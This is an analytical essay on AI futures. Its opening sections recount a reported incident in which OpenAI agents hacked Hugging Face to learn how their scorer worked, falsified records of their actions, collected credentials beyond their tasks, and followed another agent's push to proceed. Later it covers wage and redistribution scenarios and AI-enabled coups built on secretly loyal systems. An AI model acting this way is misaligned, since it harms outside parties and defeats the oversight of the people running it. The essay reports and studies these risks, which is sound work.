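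The agents had quickly found a way to produce the codes without solving the tasks. But they expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for such cheating, so the attack was unnecessary.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 per cent of the records they examined, all small in scale. The agents aimed these efforts at the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a shorter summary of the investigation that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

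Some agents read the messages, called the attack unethical and refused to join. Another recognised that it shouldn't harm a real company, but went ahead after a different agent told it to proceed within six minutes.

OpenAI's staff saw early signs of this behaviour in late May. The company did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly reported the attack.

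The outside investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove confidential details, although the investigators say it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They relied on AI agents, which often made mistakes, to analyse most of the material because there was so much of it. They didn't examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

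### What the incident is evidence of

Alexander thinks the break-in is a textbook case of misalignment. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but they had learned to value success and took steps that their developers didn't intend. Soares called the break-in "GPT's first felony", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

Some agents' behavior does support one part of the argument for sudden takeover. They stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access because these might be useful later. Researchers had long predicted that a system with an ordinary goal would gather resources in this way. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but the prediction never depended on volition or consciousness.

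The evidence for self-preservation is weaker. Under the same prediction, a system should resist being switched off, but at Hugging Face some agents deliberately ended their own runs to help the others learn about the scorer. Their behavior differs from Sable's, though it is hardly reassuring, since it made the group more effective. Alexander cites a distinction by the writer Samuel Hammond between AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, and truly rogue AI, which escapes its servers and acts to evade human control.

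The agents' fixation on the scorer looks more like Christiano's warning about measurement. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack, but the agents pursued a passing score even when the task was impossible. The company found that complex cheating had become more common during an earlier training run that rewarded it. A wrong test score matters less than a flaw in the measures that guide a whole society, which are the subject of Christiano's story. But the mechanism is the same, and it operated while people could still check the results.

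Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the attention to the agents is misplaced. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames the company for neglecting basic engineering. She adds that talk of autonomous machines suits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products look powerful. OpenAI's account supports her criticism of its engineering. The company was already monitoring many of its training runs, but not these tests. It says the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it had by then improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

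Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Khlaaf that known precautions would have prevented the incident. In their September response, AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take such precautions, had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

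This is a large concession, because their case for control depends on what people will do as well as what they could do. The agents had much more power than OpenAI thought it had given them. Slow adoption elsewhere gave no protection, because the agents got this power in a laboratory, where a new system can begin work on its first day.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the incident also supports their view because the agents' behaviour became public while they were still bad at covering their tracks and far from able to cause serious harm. If dangers keep appearing in mild forms first, people can respond to each one. The Foundation for American Innovation's commentary makes a similar case with the Morris worm, a program that disabled about a tenth of the computers on the internet in 1988. A graduate student released it as an experiment, and the shock led to the first emergency response team for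 computer security.

Alexander answers a similar argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. He compares someone who takes comfort from the mild result to a patient who decides that cancer isn't so bad because the first symptom is a cough. The comparison is fair if the danger grows with capability, but the two sides disagree about whether it does. A single mild incident is consistent with both a future in which people learn from each failure and one in which later systems hide their failures better.

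OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that its models had been misaligned. It also reported that when it repeated this kind of test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. If an unprotected agent had a 1 in 100 chance of attacking an outside system, a hundredfold reduction would lower that chance to 1 in 10,000. A company that ran a million protected agents would still expect about 100 attacks.

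The break-in also doesn't prove that alignment training fails. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher whom Alexander quotes, suspects that some of the models had received no such training, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If he is right, the incident is weak evidence about the methods that Amodei and others hope will work. It would be more informative to give fully trained models the same impossible tasks without telling them that anyone was watching.

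The incident also bears on the hope that friendly AI will protect people from hostile AI. Albergotti (2026) argues in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that this idea was put to a real test and failed. Hugging Face used an AI model to work out what had happened, but only after the attack had succeeded. However, this was one company caught by surprise, so the case is weak evidence of what prepared defenders could do.

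The break-in provides very little evidence about gradual disempowerment, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what they were doing, and nobody outside the company depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about systems that people could switch off in principle but have come to depend on too much to do so. Testing their view would require evidence from places that have relied on AI for years, such as a tax office that tries to go back to human staff.

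## What do the scenarios assume about jobs and income?

AI could stay under perfect control and still leave most people poorer. The abundance story tends to assume that high output means high incomes for everyone, but people get a share of output only if they work, own something or receive money from somebody else. People worried about losing their wages to machines long before today's AI. Keynes raised the concern in 1930, and activists raised it again in the Triple Revolution memorandum, which they sent to the American president in 1964.

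### An economy that triples while pay falls

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners receive 40. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, is 60 per cent. AI then triples output to 300, but the labour share falls to 15 per cent. Workers now receive 45, a quarter less than before, while the owners' income rises to 255.

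Workers would need 20 per cent of the new output to keep their current income. A government could tax the owners to make up the difference, but the cost depends heavily on the government's goal.

| Aim of the transfer | Income workers need | Transfer | Share of output | Share of owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore workers' old income | 60 | 15 | 5% | 6% |
| Match what they would have earned without AI | 75 | 30 | 10% | 12% |
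| Restore their 60 per cent share | 180 | 135 | 45% | 53% |

The middle row assumes that output grows by 10 per cent a year, tripling in about eleven and a half years, and that workers' income would otherwise have grown by 2 per cent a year. People who disagree about whether redistribution will be easy or will take a revolution may simply have different rows in mind.

These totals also don't show who loses. Suppose AI replaces half of 100 workers who each earn 0.6. The other 50 share the remaining 45, so they earn 0.9 each, 50% more than before. Bringing the unemployed back to 0.6 each would cost 30, twice the fall in total earnings, unless the government also taxed the workers who gained.

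Anthropic's economic model has a similar split. In its extreme scenario, American output is growing by 15 per cent a year by 2030, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. According to The State of AI, a website that examined the results, people in management, professional, sales and office jobs earn 11.5 per cent less, and almost 18 per cent of them are unemployed. Everyone else's pay rises by about a third.

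In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), an economist uses this kind of arithmetic to argue that the problem is manageable. In one case, based on Amodei's predictions, AI displaces three-quarters of labour income and the labour share falls to 22.9 per cent, but the economy grows by 10 per cent a year. After ten years, a transfer of 5.3 per cent of output would give workers as a group what they would have earned without AI. American payroll taxes raise about 6 per cent of output, so the government could achieve much of this transfer by taxing spending instead of work.

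Another case follows the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects little from AI. Growth rises from 2 to 2.1 per cent a year and the labour share falls to 56.6 per cent. Workers need a transfer of only 2.7 per cent of output, but after ten years AI has made the economy about 1 per cent larger. The transfer is therefore nearly three times what AI has added, compared with about a tenth in the fast-growth case. Owners could afford it in both cases, but the fight over it might be more bitter if AI adds little than if it adds a lot.

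Governments also get much of their revenue from taxes on wages, so they could lose income just as more people need help. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) examine how this could affect American government debt, using scenarios that combine faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for owners of capital. They particularly value policies that would work in several of these scenarios.

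### Will people run out of tasks?

How far the labour share falls depends on what work is left for people. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats all work as a collection of small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet is near the bottom, while walking over rough ground is much higher, although people find it easy. As computers improve, machines can do tasks higher up the ranking.

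In this model, automation initially raises wages because it makes the economy more productive, which increases the value of the work that machines can't do. It also pushes pay down by crowding workers into fewer tasks, and this later becomes the stronger effect. Eventually people compete directly with machines, and their wage falls to the cost of using a machine instead. In one illustration, wages climb until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then soon drop by about 85 per cent.

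In the long run, wages depend on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can get. If there are always harder tasks that only people can do, wages may rise forever. But the human brain has finite computing capacity, so there may be a limit, and machines that passed it could do every task that people can. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | What happens |
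|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No limit; machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | Output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages roughly keep up |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse; output ends up growing by 18 per cent a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years and growth takes off sooner |
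| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some always remain | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

The size of the wage collapse follows from the numbers Korinek and Suh chose. The wage falls from about 1.4 units to 0.5, a drop of nearly two-thirds, then stays there while output keeps growing by 18 per cent a year.

An endless supply of tasks that only humans can do doesn't guarantee good wages either. Workers stay scarce only if the stock of machines and buildings grows fast enough to keep up with automation. With the same numbers, faster automation makes wages grow faster as long as machines take over less than 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth, and above 18 per cent they collapse.

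Korinek and Suh try other assumptions. If 10 per cent of output goes to the owners of resources in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Wages may hold up if society reserves enough jobs for humans, such as priests and judges. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while most people's work loses its value.

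The economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, also concludes that workers' share of income will eventually fall to zero. In his model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work. If that computing power were valuable enough, wages could be higher than today's even as workers' share of income shrank towards zero.

In Korinek and Suh's main model, nobody becomes poor when wages collapse, because a single representative household does all the work and owns all the machines. It gains more as an owner than it loses in wages. Real households, however, own very different amounts. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) summarises a study in which economists and AI experts forecast the effects of extremely rapid AI progress by 2030. They predicted that by 2050 the richest tenth of Americans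 would hold 80 per cent of the wealth and only 55 per cent of adults would be working or looking for work. But they expected growth of only 3.5 per cent a year, about a fifth of the rate in the AGI simulations.

### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so low

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gets a far smaller result by multiplying a few numbers:

1. AI could affect about 20 per cent of the economy's tasks.
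2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 per cent of those within ten years, which makes 4.6 per cent of all tasks.
3. AI would cut the total cost of each such task by about 14 per cent.

Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14 per cent gives a total productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over the decade.

If companies used AI for every task counted in the first step, the gain would still be under 3 per cent. For a much larger gain, AI would have to do more kinds of work, save more on each task, or help people invent new things. If it took over half of all work and halved the cost of that work, the same multiplication would give 25 per cent, although the method is only meant for small changes.

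One fair criticism is that the inputs are old. The 20 per cent comes from a 2023 assessment of language models, and the 23 per cent from research on computer vision. The calculation also leaves out new scientific discoveries. Acemoglu doesn't expect these to matter much within ten years, while Amodei expects them to matter most.

Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario is closer to Acemoglu's estimate than it looks. In it, machines take over about 4 per cent of all tasks in the first decade, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6 per cent. But automation drives all the growth in that scenario, so the gain from each task has to be much larger than in Acemoglu's estimate. Data on how much money companies save on the tasks they have already given to AI would help decide between the two.

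### Would better skills be enough?

The World Economic Forum's scenarios for 2030 vary along two axes, workers' skills and whether AI progresses exponentially or gradually.

| | Many workers have AI skills | Few workers have AI skills |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential progress | Supercharged Progress: old occupations disappear and new ones grow quickly | The Age of Displacement: companies automate faster than workers can retrain |
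| Gradual progress | Co-Pilot Economy: people and AI mostly work together | Stalled Progress: a few companies and places gain while others fall behind |

In The Age of Displacement, technology does more than half of all tasks, compared with 22 per cent in 2025, and unemployment soars. Supercharged Progress is meant to be a better scenario, with world output growing by nearly 10 per cent a year, but wages still plummet across most sectors. Some people oversee hundreds of AI agents, and workers with AI skills earn much more than others. Even people in care and hospitality slowly lose pay as other workers compete for their jobs.

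In the forum's own account, good training and fast growth together don't produce high wages for most people. Skills determine who gets the new jobs, but the number of jobs and the division of income also depend on whether employers still need people and who owns the AI. The forum's scenarios have no axis for either factor, while the British government's newer scenarios at least score job displacement separately.

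In the forum's survey of more than 10,000 executives, 54 per cent expected AI to displace existing jobs and 24 per cent expected it to create new ones. Nearly 45 per cent expected higher profit margins, but only 12 per cent expected higher wages. Executives may be wrong about AI, but their expectations about wages matter because they help to set pay.

### A million dollars each

*AI 2040: Plan A* explains how people would get an income without jobs, which other abundance stories leave out. Rodriguez and Cox report that in the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. The government pays every adult a citizen's dividend, funded by selling permits for robots and AI chips.

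The permits are valuable because the number of robots and chips is limited. In 2032 America allows 80 million robots, and a permit costs about $200,000. If the government sold all the permits in one year, it would raise $16 trillion, more than half of America's current annual GDP. That would pay 250 million adults $45,000 each, with almost $5 trillion left over.

Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, which quotes the scenario, puts the dividend at $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* instead gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035.

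Alexander's dividend grows 64-fold between 2033 and 2035, while the scenario's economy grows by about 85 per cent a year, or 3.4-fold over the two years. The dividend's share of output would therefore have to be about 19 times larger in 2035 than in 2033, which is possible only if it starts at no more than about 5 per cent. But in 2033, paying $25,000 to each of 250 million adults would take over $6 trillion, so the American economy would already have to be about four times its present size.

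The other set of figures is easier to believe. The dividend rises from $45,000 to $1 million in three years, a 22-fold increase. Growing at 85 per cent a year, the economy expands about sixfold in that time, so the dividend's share of output would have to rise to about three and a half times its starting level. After 2035 the dividend grows more slowly than the economy.

Both versions require far faster growth than any large economy has ever achieved. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which world output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70 per cent a year.

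The dollar amounts are also hard to interpret. Alexander says they are adjusted for extreme deflation. The dividend follows the production of computing power, which grows much faster than the supply of most other things. Someone whose dividend rises 64-fold might be able to buy 64 times as much AI but still be unable to afford a house by the sea, because land stays scarce, as it does in Altman's essay.

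People outside America get far less. The American government sends adults in the rest of the world, except in China, which has its own boom, an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. The American dividend is about 38 times larger at the start and 100 times larger by 2035. Even so, $1,200 would be a lot of money in the poorest countries, and most abundance stories don't include such a specific payment for them.

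### Why would anyone pay?

A citizen's dividend depends on the government wanting to pay it. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that governments may lose their reason to do so. They compare AI to oil, noting that some oil-rich states neglect schools and roads. If AI does most of the work, every government and company could end up in the same position as those states. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then replace employees from the bottom of the hierarchy up.

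Under Plan A, 8 per cent of people work and the rest depend on a payment that politicians set. Drago and Laine would rather prevent this dependence by spreading AI that makes ordinary people more productive and by strengthening democracy before people lose their bargaining power.

Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the income for its citizens. This suggests that the order of events matters, and that people would be safer if they gained a legal right to the dividend while employers and governments still need them. Whether they could defend that right later would depend more on power than on economics.

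OpenAI describes a more hopeful scenario in which fewer people depend on transfers. Until now, someone who needed market research, software or design usually had to join an organisation, hire one or raise enough money to build one. AI agents could give these abilities directly to individuals, who would then start their own businesses.

This would help people with a good idea and no money. But if everyone can rent the same agent, nobody gains an advantage over competitors. Prices would fall, and customers and the owners of the agents might gain more than the people running the businesses. OpenAI's story works best if people still contribute something the agents can't, such as local knowledge or a customer's trust. That brings back Korinek and Suh's question of whether the tasks only people can do will run out.

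### Can an economy be too productive for its customers?

In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario written as a memo from June 2028. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. The people they lay off stop spending, so companies lose customers and cut more jobs. American unemployment passes 10 per cent, and share prices fall 38 per cent from their peak.

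On the next trading day, shares in several software, payment and delivery companies fell sharply. Investors were also reacting to new tariffs and other AI news, so it is hard to say how much the story contributed.

Critics pointed out that all output is somebody's income. When a company saves money on wages, its owners or customers can spend or invest that money. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, argued that higher productivity lowers prices and raises real incomes. Other critics objected that the central bank and the government would intervene as unemployment doubled.

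A slump is still possible, even though the critics are right about the accounting. In the earlier example, suppose workers spend 95 per cent of their income and owners spend half. Before AI, people spend 77 of the 100 units, and somebody has to invest the other 23. After AI, they spend about 170 of the 300, which leaves 130 to invest. If companies can't find enough worthwhile projects for that much investment, they will sell less than they could make, and output won't reach 300.

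Korinek and Suh avoid this problem by assuming that all savings go into new machines, which is partly why their AGI economies grow so fast. The government could also avoid it by giving money to people who would spend it. The Citrini story therefore requires very capable AI, investment that falls short, and a government response that is too small or too late. All three can happen together, but the whole sequence is much less likely than its most convincing step.

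### What the job figures show so far

The most discussed evidence comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who use records from the payroll company ADP. The Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* cites an earlier version of their study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which found a relative fall of 16 per cent in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", the three researchers put employment of workers this age in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers.

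The gap fits the first stage of Drago and Laine's story, in which companies stop hiring juniors. It also fits milder scenarios, such as the British government's Slow Burn, where AI progress slows and mostly junior staff lose their jobs. The figure compares two groups, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of these young workers have lost their jobs.

The Economic Security Project also cites some evidence on pay. José Azar, Mireia Gine and Javier Sanz-Espín studied 138 million American workers and found that after ChatGPT's release, average wages at firms that can replace labour with AI fell by 4.5 per cent relative to firms that can't.

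Other data are more encouraging. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* describes research by Ramp, which manages company expenses, and the data provider Revelio Labs. Companies that made heavy use of AI increased their staff by 10 to 12 per cent relative to similar companies that adopted it more slowly, and the same was true of early-career staff. But the heavy users may have taken business and workers from rivals. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard add that growing companies tend to spend more on everything, including AI, so the growth may have come before the heavy use of AI.

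Fortune (2026) reported in September that the American labour share had fallen to 52.8 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947. Profit margins are at a record high. The economist Gregory Daco told the magazine that the productivity gains behind this pattern largely predate the AI boom, so AI may not be the main cause, even though the pattern resembles the start of the worked example. Economists measure the labour share in several ways, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 60 per cent in the example.

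This is closest to the World Economic Forum's slower futures and Acemoglu's modest expectations, and doesn't resemble Korinek and Suh's wage collapse or the mass unemployment in Plan A. But wages also rise at first in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, so a healthy labour market today doesn't rule out a collapse later. Better early signs would be how quickly AI takes over the tasks that people still do, and whether the workers it displaces find other work that pays as well.

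## Who holds power in the scenarios, and who writes them?

The Terminator and abundance stories both treat humanity as one group, so they leave out who has power over whom. Economists who study AI and wages, by contrast, divide a country into workers and owners.

### Splitting up humanity

Even if AI does exactly what its operators want, the future could be pleasant or grim depending on who those operators are and who depends on them.

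The owners of AI might gain power as well as money. A handful of firms control the computing power, data, chips and models behind advanced AI, and *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), an opinion article in Social Europe, argues that this market power can become power to set rules. If most hospitals and banks ran on one company's model, its decisions about price and access would affect patients and borrowers much as a law would. The company would have less power if the hospitals and banks could easily switch to a rival.

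Countries that buy AI also depend on the countries that build it. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would run half of the federal government's operations within two years. But two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will run the country's flagship AI data centre, as the political scientist Seva Gunitsky notes in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026). That June, an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the controls ended on 30 June. Even a rich country with excellent AI services could lose them because of a decision in Washington. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that the leading countries or companies could use a temporary advantage to become permanently dominant.

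Citizens may also have reason to fear AI that works perfectly for their rulers, even without superintelligence. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six existing systems for surveillance, predictive policing and manipulating information. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) reports that the systems came from both democracies and authoritarian states, and that one was a network of cameras that reads car number plates. The features that helped authoritarian practices, such as merging huge databases and leaving gaps in oversight, didn't depend on the type of government or on very accurate AI. Six hand-picked cases can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that democracy alone doesn't prevent it.

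### Seizing power with fewer helpers

More capable AI could let a small group take over a whole country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can seize or run a country alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers.
2. These people can refuse to help, which limits what anyone at the top can do.
3. AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design could do much of their work, and armed robots could replace soldiers.
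4. Whoever controls these systems could make them loyal to one person.
5. That person would no longer need many people's cooperation. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their force, because AI could replace the strikers.

Unlike Skynet, the AI in this argument is dangerous because it obeys its operators too well. Solving alignment doesn't remove that danger if alignment only means making AI do what the person in charge wants. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has a similar problem, since people keep control of AI but very few of them hold power.

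The three researchers describe several ways to get loyal systems. A president could openly demand that military AI put his orders first. The head of an AI company could secretly tell its systems to build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on. A small group could also keep the best systems to itself and use them to plan a coup or hack other people's robots. It might not need the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when other forces didn't intervene.

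They illustrate this with a short scenario. In 2030 the American government puts advanced AI development under one man, Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He has this AI make every new system secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House on Reeves's orders.

The weakest step is that Reeves's project supplies the AI for drones, tanks and communications. If the Pentagon bought its systems from two independent developers, he would have to corrupt both systems or use one to defeat the other. But the Pentagon might not have two developers to choose from, because in the scenario the government has already merged all the leading projects into one.

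*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the extreme form of power concentration a "snap coup", in which whoever controls a superintelligence can overturn any political or military authority. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the anonymous writer nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent, if superintelligence arrives this century and somebody solves alignment. For a reader who puts the chance of both conditions being met at 50 per cent, that comes to about 12 per cent overall.

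Most of the estimate comes from routes that involve heads of government. Routes that involve only company leaders account for about 8 percentage points, because a company would have to get past its own government. These numbers are partly gut feeling, but the reasoning behind them suggests that nationalising an AI company could remove one of the main obstacles to a coup.

### Could anything replace a soldier's refusal?

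Developers could build AI that refuses to help with a coup. But in a disputed election both sides may claim to be the lawful government, so the system would have to decide whose orders count. Whoever trains the system could also remove the refusal, perhaps secretly.

Human soldiers can refuse individually, while copies of one AI model might all make the same choice. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents refused to take part, which suggests that copies don't always act alike, but enough others joined for the attack to succeed.

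Another option is to keep people in charge of weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might want its enemies to do this, because a fully automated army would have no human compassion to restrain it. Generals will be reluctant to agree if machines are faster and cheaper, so the rule would probably need a treaty and a way to check that armies follow it.

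Davidson and his colleagues also want outside audits of AI for secret loyalties, openness from companies about what their systems can do, and strong security against insiders who might tamper with training. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but they think most leaders have a reason to support the protections early on, when nobody yet knows who would win a struggle for control.

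Gunitsky, who wrote an article about this with the security expert Bruce Schneier, doubts that rulers can stop depending on people. AI systems need engineers to maintain and retrain them, and a ruler can't easily judge their technical work. During a revolt, the engineers could delay a warning by a few hours or make a recognition system fail. Gunitsky compares them to Rome's Praetorian Guard, which was supposed to protect the emperors but abandoned Nero for a rival.

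Russia's behaviour fits this argument. When technology workers began to leave in 2022, the government deferred their military service and subsidised their mortgages. Officials can also resist software used to monitor them. A Chinese system compared data from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, but local governments started to scale it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

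This objection is strong for the near future but weaker against *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is about systems that outperform top experts and so could replace the engineers too. Gunitsky says only that AI won't run itself "for the foreseeable future". A dozen engineers would also protect citizens much less than a hundred thousand soldiers who might refuse to shoot at a crowd. The Praetorians later auctioned off the empire, which did nothing for ordinary Romans.

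AI could also strengthen citizens. In the hopeful half of *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026), people use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their own past statements, which today takes time and expertise. This would make it harder to win votes with bad arguments, but it wouldn't stop a ruler who no longer needed votes.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful test for all these stories. Concentrated power isn't a catastrophe in itself, so a scenario must also explain how someone uses it to do harm and why nobody can correct the harm. *AI-Enabled Coups* explains this by arguing that the people who would normally resist are no longer needed. That holds only if AI has replaced nearly all of them, including the engineers.

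### Who gets to write the future?

The people who write scenarios decide whose problems appear in them. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) studied who these people are. They searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for papers from January 2015 to January 2025 that used scenarios to explore new technologies. Of 555 records, 59 qualified, and 21 of those were mainly about AI.

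They sorted the papers by how much say participants had. An expert here is someone with professional experience with the technology or in the field where people would use it.

| What participants could do | Papers | Experts wrote | Non-experts wrote | Both wrote | AI wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the researchers did it all | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Consult: rate or comment on scenarios | 21 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
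| Include: change scenarios that researchers started | 13 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Collaborate: help create them, with less authority than the researchers | 17 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Own: lead the work and decide the outcome | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Experts alone wrote the scenarios in about half of the papers, and non-experts alone did so in a fifth. Barnett and colleagues report that non-experts played a crucial role in 64 per cent, although the counts in the table give a slightly lower figure. The 64 per cent includes papers in which non-experts only evaluated what experts had written. Participants had the final say in five papers, or 8 per cent.

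The most common purpose, in 22 papers, was to find out what the people affected by a technology need and value. The researchers usually consulted these people, which gave them little power over the result. Studies that set out to help marginalised groups imagine their own futures tended to give participants more control. In one, ovaHimba people in Namibia and Angola walked through their communities together and discussed which green energy technology they wanted.

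The review covers English-language papers from one library, so it leaves out most social science as well as the scenarios that governments and think tanks publish. Experts also shaped some of those scenarios, such as the British government's 2023 set and the Centre for Future Generations' five.

A different group might have chosen different questions. The British team made job losses a separate uncertainty only in its second set. Office workers would probably have done so in the first, since they care a great deal whether new software helps or replaces them.

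Including more people in writing a scenario doesn't by itself make it accurate. A nurse has no special insight into whether AI will automate AI research, but she knows more than a computer scientist about what happens on a ward when half the staff leave. A scenario that covers both subjects should draw on what each of them knows.

### The futures that institutions take for granted

In one study in the review, researchers worked with working-class people in Detroit to challenge the "sociotechnical imaginaries" that institutions and markets create. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, two scholars of science and society, introduced this term in 2009. A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared picture of a desirable society that science and technology can help create, and that institutions support and act on in public.

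Jasanoff and Kim compared nuclear power in America and South Korea. American institutions saw the government as a responsible regulator that would contain a dangerous technology, while South Korean institutions saw nuclear power as a way to develop the country. The two countries therefore argued about different things, though their reactors worked in much the same way.

A scenario has an author and assumptions that readers can examine. People often take an imaginary for granted, so they may not notice that it limits which scenarios they consider. If all the officials writing scenarios assume that their country must win an AI race, they may write five about how to win and none about whether to take part.

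Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, describes how shared ideas about AI influence what people build and buy. One example is predictive policing software, which is meant to show where crime will happen. In some cases, fewer than one in a hundred of its predictions were correct. Its supporters had assumed they could forecast crime much as scientists try to forecast earthquakes, but people don't follow fixed laws as rocks do. Some systems also sent police disproportionately to black neighbourhoods. Belief in a safer, more predictable city still helped bring the software into use.

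Rehak also criticises people who say that an AI system "decided" something, because this draws attention away from the organisation that built or bought it. He thinks AI systems are tools whose purposes are set by people. This is hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had ordered, though he could still be right that OpenAI is responsible.

He would like people to see AI as a tool that humans direct and society governs. That is also a picture of a desirable future, and it would become an imaginary too if governments adopted it. His argument is therefore a reason for people to say openly which picture they prefer and who would benefit from it, not a reason to do without such pictures.

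### Do doom and abundance both sell AI?

Some critics think AI companies benefit from both popular stories. They argue that a product that might cure every disease or conquer the world sounds like a good investment, because either would be the most important product ever made. Rehak makes a milder claim, suggesting that people may still talk about AGI partly because of companies' business motives. He also mentions its popularity in science fiction. A separate complaint is that talk of distant dangers distracts from present harms, which could be true whatever the companies' motives.

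If company interest explains the stories, we would expect companies to tell them when they want money, and to ask for rules that they can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. We would also expect the warnings to come mainly from people who profit from AI, and to stop when those people leave the industry.

The evidence fits the first prediction well. Grand claims about AI have been linked to fundraising since 1955, when John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and their colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a request for research money. In 2023 the news site TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

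The evidence on rules is more mixed. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful AI models. This fits the claim, because a large company can pay for lawyers and safety tests more easily than a small one. So does *Time* magazine's report a month later that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law. But Altman also told the senators that he didn't want new rules to hold back smaller companies. A company that sincerely feared its own technology might ask for licensing too, so we can't infer much about OpenAI's motives from the request.

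The third prediction fails. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 and then spoke more freely about AI's dangers. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and then led the work on *AI 2027*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, warning that a few people who controlled superhuman AI would have more power than anyone in history. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the companies from building superintelligence. Čapek's 1920 play, in which robots kill nearly everyone, was written long before AI companies existed, so it can't have been meant to advertise them.

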